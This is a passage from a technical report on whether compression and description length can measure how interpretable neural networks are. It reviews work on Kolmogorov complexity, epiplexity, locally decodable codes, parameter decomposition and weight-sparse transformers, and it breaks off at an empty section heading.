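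*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption with another design, which divides the dictionary into groups of related entries. Making dictionaries smaller causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that when there are too few entries, one entry may blend two related features and represent neither correctly. This happens because reconstructing both features imperfectly can produce less total error than reconstructing only one perfectly, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily fix it. Matryoshka autoencoders might have this problem too, since their innermost dictionaries are small.

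### Are trained networks like shortest programs?

Training doesn't look for the shortest program, so neural networks might be easier to read than the superoptimizer's programs. Trained networks are far from the shortest possible. Pruning can remove many of their weights with little harm to their performance, and large networks often learn faster than small ones even when a small one could do the job.

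Training may also favour readable structure. A program like the four-instruction sign function is very hard to improve gradually, because changing any part affects every case. Human programmers avoid writing such code because they know they will have to change it. Training changes a network thousands of times, in small steps, and the parts have to keep working together throughout. Engineers also often add random noise during training, which penalises mechanisms that fail if a single part is slightly off. So training might favour parts that do fairly separate jobs and pass information to each other in a common code.

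Some layers of language models seem to use a common code. When they make a word more likely, they add roughly the same direction that represents that word at the input. But many models use a single table of directions for both input and output, which forces the two to match, so the match is weaker evidence of a common code than it seems.

The argument seems plausible, but a network can have many unnecessary weights and still be hard to read. Superposition saves dimensions rather than weights, so a network with billions of redundant weights may still have too few dimensions to give every feature its own dimension. A wider network has more dimensions, but it may also learn more features. Zhang attributes his pruning results to ordinary training organising a computation across all the weights. This explanation also counts against the idea that training separates jobs cleanly.

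What is easy to train may also not be easy for people to read. Sparse autoencoders learn through the same kind of small steps as other networks, and Chanin and colleagues found that this training produced an entry for words starting with S that did not activate on "short".

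## Can complexity theory separate structure from mere shortness?

Kolmogorov complexity counts all bits of a description equally, whether they describe a pattern or an accident. A million coin flips have about the highest complexity a million-bit string can have, but they contain almost nothing to understand. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have tried to measure only the part of a description that captures structure, which some of them call meaningful information. We can compare their measures on three strings of a million bits each: a string of zeros, a record of a million coin flips, and an English text of 125,000 characters at 8 bits each.

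### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov made the first proposal in talks in 1973 and 1974. He used a finite set S containing the string x as a model of x. To describe x, one describes S and then uses log₂|S| bits to give x's position in an ordered list of the set's members.

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. For a string x of a million tosses, a good model is the set of all strings of that length with the same number of heads. Describing this set takes very few bits and specifying x's position in it takes about 918,000, so the total is close to the best possible. The set of all million-bit strings is a worse model because it misses the bias, and specifying the position takes the full million bits. The set that contains only x also gives a total of about 918,000 bits, but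 all of them are used to describe the set, as if every toss were part of the pattern.

The structure function gives the number of bits still missing after the best model of at most α bits:

h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the three strings, it might look like this. The figures for the text are guesses based on the kind of model a person might try.

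| Bits allowed for the model | Bits missing, zeros | Bits missing, coin flips | Bits missing, English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 | 510,000 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 950,000 | 200,000 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 750,000 | 0 |

A short model is enough for the zeros. For the coin flips, each bit added to the model shortens the rest of the description by only one bit, because the model can only copy out flips. For the text, a thousand bits on letter frequencies save almost half a million bits, and another 49,000 on common words and grammar save 310,000 more. After that, the model can only copy out the text, so each added bit again saves only one.

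In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the length of the model at this turning point as the amount of meaningful information in x, and the remaining bits as noise. They compare this to sending a picture of rain by saying that it shows rain and letting the receiver draw the drops at random. They also prove that, for any limit α, the set that leaves the fewest bits missing is also one in which x is as typical a member as possible, up to a small error. This is a good reason to consider that set the best model of its size.

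### Sophistication and effective complexity

In 1988 Moshe Koppel turned this idea into a single number, called sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) defines it as

soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) among sets S that contain x and have K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

It is the length of the model part of a two-part description whose total length is within c bits of the shortest. This length is perhaps 100 bits for the zeros and for the coin flips, and 50,000 bits for the text if the table is right.

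The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar measure that uses a probability distribution E, which they call an ensemble, in place of a set. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) describes how it works. The total information is

Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E),

where H(E) is the entropy of the ensemble. One looks for the ensembles with the smallest total, and the smallest K(E) among them is the effective complexity. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, prove that incompressible strings such as the coin flips have low effective complexity, and that some other strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

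The English text probably isn't one of those strings. Both definitions allow any model, including ones that no person would try. Suppose the shortest program for the text is 250,000 bits long. One could run every program of up to 250,000 bits side by side and list their outputs, stopping when the list reaches a certain length. This would take an impractically long time, but the instructions fit in a few hundred bits, and a position in the list takes about 250,000 bits. If the text is on the list, this description is about as short as the shortest program, and its model part is tiny. *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that a set of this kind works for nearly all strings. The exceptions are exotic strings closely related to the question of which programs ever stop. The text's sophistication is therefore probably a few hundred bits, hardly more than that of the coin flips.

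Even if the text were an exception, nobody could prove it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem of Chaitin's that implies no fixed system of mathematics can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above some limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

Another problem is that a small change in the margin c can change the sophistication drastically, according to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013). For example, suppose a 50,000-bit model gives the shortest total and a 1,000-bit model gives a total 10 bits longer. Then the sophistication is 50,000 if c is 5, and 1,000 if c is 15.

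Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted that their measure depends on which ensembles the "eye of the beholder" considers. This may help here, because an observer could refuse to count a list of every short program's outputs as a model. Limiting how long the decoder may run is a more principled way to exclude such a list.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from the example of encrypted messages. In standard information theory, an intercepted message can contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt it. Usable information counts only what some predictor in a chosen family V can extract:

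I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the average number of bits needed to encode Y using the best predictor in a family V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same for predictors that don't see X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a more limited family, processing X can add usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text.

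Let Y be the next character in a string and X the characters before it. A string of zeros then has no usable information, because the next character was never in doubt. Coin flips have none either, because earlier flips don't help predict the next one. English text has some, since a "q" makes a "u" very likely. This ranks text highest, as desired, but the string 010101... gets a full bit per digit, the maximum for a binary string, although its pattern is trivial. Usable information measures how much X improves predictions of Y, and a predictor may need to know very little to make them.

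The idea is still useful for networks. Suppose two neurons are each 0 or 1 at random, and Y is 1 if exactly one is active. Together they determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is one bit. But if V contains only predictors that take a weighted sum of the activations and convert it into a probability, the best of them gives Y = 1 a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about network representations in general. The choice of V specifies how simple a reader of the activations has to be, though the readers in V are formulas and not people.

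### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues set out to measure how much a predictor has to know. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to data and run within a time limit T, and choose the program P* with the smallest

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over the data that a source X produces. The length |P*| is the epiplexity of X, and the other term is its time-bounded entropy. This is a two-part code with a time limit, which rules out listing every short program's outputs.

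A source that always produces zeros has very little entropy or epiplexity. A million coin flips have a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. English text should have plenty of both, because a fast program needs to contain many facts about English to predict it well.

The time limit also changes the result for pseudorandom sequences, which no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. Such a sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short seed specifies it, but Finzi and colleagues prove that to a fast observer it has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. They prove much less about high epiplexity, showing only that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, it can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For some natural data, it seems to grow far faster than that.

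Nobody can search through all fast programs, so the experiments use neural networks as the programs. Counting the bits in the weight file would greatly overestimate |P|. In the simpler of two methods, Finzi and colleagues instead add up how much better the finished network predicts each training example than the network did when it first saw that example:

|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)).

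Z_i is the i-th example, P_i is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the finished network. The sum is near zero for random data, because the network never improves, and small for simple data, because the network improves quickly and then stops. The sum is large only if the network keeps improving for a long time. The other method is more rigorous but 2 to 10 times slower, and its estimates are usually several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

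One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, so both had low epiplexity. They kept improving on rule 54, which had high epiplexity even though the program that generated its data was just as short as the other two.

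Networks with more compute can also find less structure. For rule 54, epiplexity first rose with compute, then suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think the smaller networks learned how moving patterns behave and collide, while the larger ones had enough compute to apply the rule step by step. They expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

In another experiment, networks learned from records of chess games. Putting the final position before the moves, rather than after them, made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. Networks trained with the position first were later much better at judging which player was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles. Among natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where over 99 percent of the information was random.

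These experiments measure how much a network learns from its data, which Finzi and colleagues want to know so they can choose training data. The experiments do not test whether a person could understand what the network learned.

### Structure and noise in a weight file

For a ZIP program, the best model of a trained network's weight file is typically a bell curve. Under that model, only the width of the curve counts as structure, and everything the network has learned counts as noise.

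Details that have no effect on behaviour, such as the order of the neurons within a layer, are noise by almost any standard, and a better model leaves them out.

Other cases depend on what someone wants to know. Suppose a language model has learned French grammar and memorised a stranger's phone number. The grammar counts as structure because it helps predict many things, while the phone number is about as random as coin flips. But someone checking whether the model leaks private data wants to know about the phone number. Similarly, the statistical model could be the set of all networks that a training program might produce from different 32-bit seeds, which leaves 32 bits of noise. If the seed determines which of two mechanisms the network learns, the mechanism is part of the noise.

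*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity by lossy compression of its weights. In networks learning modular multiplication, where the answer is the remainder after a product is divided by a fixed number, complexity rose during memorisation of the examples and fell sharply when the network found the general rule. Without regularisation, a pressure towards simpler weights, the network never found the rule and its complexity stayed high. Such a drop is good evidence that the network contains a simple mechanism, but the measure doesn't identify that mechanism.

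### Would the structural part be readable?

Even if someone found the right split between structure and noise, the structural part could still be hard to read. K(S) is the length of the shortest program for the set S, and shortest programs contain almost no redundancy, whether they output a string or a set that models it.

The problem is worse for the exotic strings with high sophistication. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) shows that, with a slightly relaxed definition, the meaningful part of a string contains the same information as the beginning of the halting sequence, an infinite list of zeros and ones that records whether each program ever stops. No program can compute this sequence. A complete account of the structure in a string with high sophistication would therefore be equivalent to a table of which programs stop, which is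 unlikely to help anyone understand the string.

Most of these measures are uncomputable. The structure function can be approximated from above by trying more and more programs, but there is no way to know how close the approximation is. Bauwens proves that such one-sided approximation is impossible for a more stable version of sophistication, even allowing very large errors. Epiplexity is easier to estimate, but *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives an easily computed signal that a network could use directly in training.

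### What does a bound on length prove?

Complexity theory may be more useful for showing what short explanations can't do. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f and an explanation as another function g that approximates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is below some threshold. Rao's central theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

for a constant c, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is very short. If g matched f on every input, then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

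The theorem is correct but follows almost immediately from the definition of K. It is also easy to read too much into it, because K(f) is the length of the shortest program for the function, not the size of the weight file. For a network whose last layer is all zeros, "it always outputs zero" is a short explanation with no errors, whatever the other weights are. The theorem also can't show that a particular page-long explanation is wrong. That would require a proof that K(f) exceeds the page's length of around 24,000 bits, and Chaitin's theorem probably rules out such a proof.

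The theorem also guarantees only that a simpler description will make at least one error. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a single random 1,000-bit password and 0 for everything else. The description "it always outputs 0" is far simpler than the network and is wrong for only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so whether the error matters depends on who knows the password.

Some of Rao's further results need stronger assumptions than the paper states:

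- Rao claims that a simpler explanation always has some average error. If nobody ever enters the password, the average error in the example above is exactly zero. The claim holds for a finite set of inputs if every input has some chance of occurring.
- Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For yes-or-no outputs this means something, but if outputs can be arbitrarily close together, the limit is zero.
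- Rao argues that explanations of smooth functions must get exponentially longer as the number of input dimensions grows. This can't be true of all smooth functions, because a constant function is smooth and one number describes it.
- For a random yes-or-no function of n bits, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But one could store 60 percent of the answers and guess the rest, which would be wrong only about 20 percent of the time. The proof works for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length.

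Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The argument assumes that the lower limit for the worst error grows as models become more complex, but the formula gives no reason to expect that. Regulators might also accept an explanation that makes no prediction for some inputs, which Rao's definition doesn't allow.

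The corrected result about random functions still shows that some functions have no short explanation that is even roughly right. For nearly every function of 20 input bits, an explanation that is right more than three quarters of the time takes at least 189,000 bits. Networks that do well on new data have learned something more regular than a random function, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

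Rao's definition of "interpretable" also has little to do with how easy a program is to read, because K(g) depends only on the function g and not on how it is written. Massalin's four-instruction sign program and the plain version in C compute the same function, so by this definition they are equally interpretable. Rao leaves measures that better fit human cognition to future work.

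## Does a description explain more when it comes in separable parts?

Rao's definition doesn't account for how much of a program someone has to read to answer a question about it. The plain C version of the sign function is easier to use than Massalin's in large part because a reader can answer questions from a smaller part of it. A description has locality if a reader can answer a question from a small part of it.

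In *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, Gietelink Oldenziel proposes that one thing a ZIP file lacks is locality, which would let someone answer a question about one part of the original network by looking at a small part of the compressed version. ZIP replaces repeated stretches of a file with references to earlier ones, so a decoder usually can't start in the middle. He also uses results about locally decodable codes to suggest that there may be a basic conflict between making a description short and making it easy to consult.

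### Do shortness and locality conflict?

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits flip on the way. With a locally decodable code, the receiver can recover any single bit of the message by reading only a few bits of the encoded message. The recovered bit must be correct with probability at least 1/2 + ε, even if an opponent has corrupted a fraction δ of the encoded message.

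The Hadamard code does this with two lookups. For every possible subset of the message's bits, it stores whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd (1) or even (0). Suppose the message is 101 and the receiver wants the first bit. They pick a random subset, say the second and third bits, and look up its entry, which is 1. Then they look up the entry for the same subset with the first bit added, which is 0. The entries differ, so the first bit must be 1. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, each lookup has at most a 10 percent chance of being wrong, so the answer is right at least 80 percent of the time. But a message of n bits has 2ⁿ subsets, so a 30-bit message needs a code of more than a billion bits.

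Gietelink Oldenziel points out that all two-query codes have this problem. According to *Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument*, the length m of such a code satisfies

m ≥ 2^(cn − 1), with c = 1 − H(1/2 + 3δε/14),

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If a tenth of the code may be corrupt and the receiver has to be right three quarters of the time, a million-bit message needs more than 2⁸¹ bits.

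However, the bound depends entirely on the corruption. If δ is 0, then c = 1 − H(1/2) = 0, and the theorem implies only that the code is at least half a bit long. Without corruption, the message itself can serve as the code, since the receiver can read any bit with one lookup. Someone trying to understand a network normally has an intact copy of the description, so these results don't show that a short description must be hard to consult.

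A commenter under the post says that even three-query locally decodable codes must grow exponentially, and links to a news article from January 2024. The commenter seems to confuse two kinds of code. Kothari and Manohar (2023), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes*, proved an exponential bound for linear codes that let a receiver recover any bit of the encoded message, not just any bit of the original. For codes that are only locally decodable, they cite three-query constructions that grow more slowly than exponentially, though still very fast. The best general lower bound they give for these codes is roughly the cube of the message length. *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) mentions an exponential bound for three-query decodable codes, but only for restricted parameter ranges.

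The more relevant results are about compressing intact data. In *On Locally Decodable Source Coding*, Makhdoumi, Huang and colleagues (2013) proved that one can compress a random sequence of n symbols, some more common than others, essentially to its entropy, the best possible size, and still recover any symbol by reading only about log n bits of the compressed file. Some conflict remains, because a biased binary sequence can't be compressed at all if the decoder may read only two bits. But the excess size shrinks quickly as the decoder reads more. *Compression with Privacy-Preserving Random Access* (2025) describes a scheme that gets within ε bits per symbol of the best size while reading a number of bits proportional to (1/ε) log(1/ε), however long the file is. *Local Decoding in Distributed Compression* (2022) notes that an ordinary computer, which reads a whole group of bits at once,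 can recover any symbol of a well-compressed sequence in constant time.

A simple way to get locality is to cut a file into blocks, compress each one separately and keep an index of where each block starts. John Wentworth, commenting on the post, thought it would be fairly easy to modify ZIP's method in some such way. The compressor can then no longer use repetitions between blocks, but this hardly matters for a weight file, where it only exploits how large weights usually are. Cutting a file of 7.6 billion weights into blocks of 1,000 gives compressed blocks of about 10,500 bits each. Each index entry takes 37 bits, so the index adds less than half a percent to the compressed size.

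The result is a short description of the weights with excellent locality, but it explains no more than the ZIP file did. The original weight file has even better locality, since anyone can look up weight number 5,000,000 directly.

### Whose parts?

Another commenter objects that there is no reason to look for parts in the original file. Explanations often have parts in some more abstract space. A researcher who asks how a language model chooses between *le* and *la* isn't asking about any particular stretch of the weight file. The answer may involve thousands of weights spread over many layers, and most of those weights may also have other functions.

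So locality has to be relative to the questions people want to ask. This makes it much more useful but harder to guarantee. Someone could get locality for any fixed list of questions by writing down all the answers and sorting them alphabetically, but that description would grow with the list and wouldn't help with a new question.

A reply in the thread suggests that understanding requires "compositional compression", which keeps clear boundaries between parts so that people can reason about one without unpacking the others. In this report's terms, such a description is modular, meaning that people can understand its parts separately and then combine them. The rules of chess are modular, since a beginner can learn how the bishop moves before learning about the knight.

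Whether a system is modular can depend on whether one describes its equations or its behavior. The commenter who compared training to a differential equation points out that one can combine two such equations by adding a term for their interaction. For two pendulums joined by a spring, one takes the equation for each pendulum and adds a term for the spring. But knowing how each pendulum swings alone isn't enough to predict how the joined pair will move, so one has to solve the combined equation from scratch. Similarly, someone might understand every part of a network without being able to predict what the parts do together.

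### Independent additivity

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find separable parts in a network's activations. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey treat them as a way of sending activations to a friend. If the friend already has the dictionary, L₀ of its D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for each word or word piece takes at most about

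L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

They compare three ways to send the activations of one layer of GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Method | Active entries | Reported bits per word piece |
|---|---|---|
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 of 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 word pieces | 1 of 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure seems to be a mistake. Choosing one of 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006. Multiplying instead gives the reported figure. The autoencoder still has the shortest messages, but its advantage over the useless dictionary is much smaller than in the table, at least if one ignores the enormous size of that dictionary. The autoencoder is also lossy, capturing 93 percent of the variance, while the other two methods are treated as lossless.

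A friend with a copy of GPT-2 would need only the text, at 16 bits per word piece, but would learn nothing from it about how GPT-2 works.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey therefore add a condition that they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active entries z₁, z₂ and so on, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Understanding the entries one at a time should be enough to understand them together, because 25,000 entries form about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn separately. An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets this condition in one sense, since its decoder, unlike one that mixes entries nonlinearly, adds the same direction for an entry whatever else is active.

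This sense is rather weak. The paper says that sending the activations themselves also satisfies independent additivity, yet elsewhere it gives them as an example of something too entangled to interpret. Meanings may not add up as easily as directions do. "Big", "blue" and "ball" combine as expected, but "fake" and "gun" do not, because a fake gun is not a gun. Feature absorption causes a similar problem, since the meaning of the entry for words starting with S depends on whether a narrower entry has taken its place.

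Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey trained autoencoders of different widths on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The widest dictionaries, with the fewest active entries, contained nearly whole digits. The narrowest contained small spots and fragments. The dictionary with the shortest total description was in between, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because the search for a short description produced reusable parts without being designed to find strokes. But the experiment used a single simple dataset, and the only evidence that strokes are easier to understand is how the pictures look.

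Description length is also a better guide than sparsity for deciding when to keep features separate. Suppose features A and B are each active 10 percent of the time. A dictionary could have one entry for each, or three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active entries on average, so optimizing for sparsity always selects it. But if A and B are independent, the two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input to specify which entries are active, and the three-entry one takes 0.954. If A and B occur together 8 percent of the time, the three-entry dictionary takes only 0.685 bits, while the two-entry one still takes 0.938.

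When one feature is a special case of another, the paper recommends sending the general feature first and the special one only if the general one is active. Suppose 10 percent of inputs mention an animal and 2 percent mention a bird. Sending "animal" and then, if needed, "bird" takes 0.541 bits on average. Separate entries for "bird" and "any other animal" take 0.544. The first version is easier to read and also shorter, but by less than half a percent, so a small error elsewhere in the search could easily outweigh the saving.

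### Splitting up the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, so even a perfect dictionary of them would leave out how the network gets from one layer's features to the next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

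W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each U and V is a list of numbers that defines a direction. A part UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures the incoming activations along V and writes the result along U. There can be more parts than the original matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method handle superposition. Δ is what the parts leave out, and training keeps it small.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix like this, so Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that meet four requirements:

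- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
- The needed parts are enough to produce the network's output, whichever of the other parts are present.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A second neural network takes the activations as input and gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 for each word piece. A part with importance 1 must stay on, while a part with importance 0 may be set anywhere from off to on. Training runs the original network with many different settings of the unimportant parts and penalises both changes in the output and high importances. This pushes the second network to mark as few parts as important as it can while keeping the output the same. A further penalty discourages parts from being important very often, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix.

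Some of the settings are random, but others come from an adversary that searches for the combination that does the most damage. The adversary is the main addition to earlier versions of the method, and it was added because much weaker tests are easy to pass. For example, two parts might have large effects that cancel out, so that switching off both would change nothing even though switching off only one would.

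Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a decomposition that is just a lookup table. Each input in the data gets its own part, which produces the right output for that input and is marked as the only important part for it. One more part, which is never important, makes the parts add up to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces the network perfectly if all the unimportant parts are switched off, and one can build it without looking at how the network works. But it fails if some of the parts for other inputs stay on, because they interfere with the right one.

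The third requirement matters for modularity because it lets people combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the network should give nearly the right output on both inputs when both sets are switched on. In principle, someone could start with single sentences and build up to an account of the whole network.

### What the parts look like

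Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed matrices containing about 28 million of those weights. The result had about 10,000 parts in use, and on average 205 of them were important for any given word piece.

As with sparse autoencoders, the parts shorten the description of what the network does on a particular input, but they don't shorten the description of the weight file. Each part contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so all of them together contain between 15 and 38 million. The parts needed for one word piece contain at most about 800,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of those in the matrices.

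The parts seem to be about as readable as the entries that transcoders find. (A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but learns to imitate what a layer does to its input.) Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well on the parts as on ordinary transcoder entries. Their method was also much less prone to splitting features. When they allowed eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the extra entries.

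Some parts cross the boundaries that engineers built into the network. The decomposition found that several attention heads in the second layer attend to recent words through one pair of parts spread across them, rather than through a separate mechanism in each head. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while ablating other parts of the same matrix changed it very little. This supports the commenter's objection that the parts of an explanation need not match the parts the thing already comes in.

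Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the network by hand. They found a part that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as ":o". The edit worked, and they only had to understand that one part to make it. But an ordinary small update trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they chose this case because it looked easy.

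### How separate are the parts?

With only the important parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training, so the 205 parts leave out much of what the network can do.

The parts are also not independent enough to meet the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the adversary could move the model's predictions from the original's by changing only supposedly unimportant parts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical.

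| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 word pieces would give a divergence of at most about 11, assuming natural logarithms. An adversary can therefore make the model far worse than random guessing without touching any part marked as important. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better results are possible, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can always combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused parts. They suggest requiring robustness only to the combinations that people are likely to try. That seems sensible, though nobody yet knows how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can be combined.

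Stricter demands also make explanations longer. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">". Fourteen parts are enough to produce this answer when all the others are switched off, but that explanation fails completely when the adversary chooses which others stay on. A stricter explanation of why the model predicts ">" right after the "u" takes 162 parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, meaning what the network does to its inputs at each step. They instead minimise the length of a description of the weights it uses, which they call "merely a proxy measure". Parts that are simple on their own can interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear functions. Their diagrams show which parts influence which others, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. They know of no general way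 to measure how simple a part's computation is.

### Training networks to have few connections

Training a network to have separable parts may be easier than finding them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

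They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the activations of everything else were replaced with their averages. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well. In Zhang's experiments, by contrast, pruning a network after training left its circuits no smaller as a share of the network.

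The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could perhaps have found the mechanism without starting from the task.

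Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text, so a higher average means deeper nesting. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A good explanation should correctly predict new kinds of mistakes, as this description did. But this circuit was harder to isolate. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217.

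When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. Yet the wider model takes more bits to describe, because there are more positions where each nonzero weight could be. Suppose a model has a million nonzero weights, at 16 bits each. Specifying each weight's location takes about 8 more bits if there are 100 million possible positions, and about 11 if there are a billion. The second model's description is 14 percent longer, but if the pattern holds, it is easier to read, because the extra bits let each connection belong to fewer mechanisms.

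However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two sets of activations, and used that translation to change an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. They call those results preliminary.

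### Do the small circuits show what the network does?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on children's stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and on the third only some did. The circuits also looked readable. But Drori then used the same search to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

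Switching off most of a network can evidently create a new mechanism. In some of Drori's circuits, a node's meaning changed once the rest of the network was switched off. One node responded to male names in the full network but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

Drori also ran one search 100 times on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the model had to pick the pronoun for the first name. A circuit can solve these by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name's gender, but this method fails when both names have the same gender. Many of the circuits failed in this way on same-gender sentences, although the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right.

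Drori blames the search for circuits rather than the sparse training, which seems fair. Like Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommends leaving random or adversarially chosen parts of the network switched on. Until someone tries this, it is hard to know how much of the 16-fold reduction would remain.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of choosing tasks. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a large text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule picked out words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested each rule on new text. For a rule to pass, keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to preserve at least 75 percent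 of the weight's benefit, and keeping it everywhere else had to preserve no more than 25 percent.

In the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed reliably. In Drori's sparse model the share was 9.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text. So sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of them still have no short description that works. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

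### Compositional interpretability

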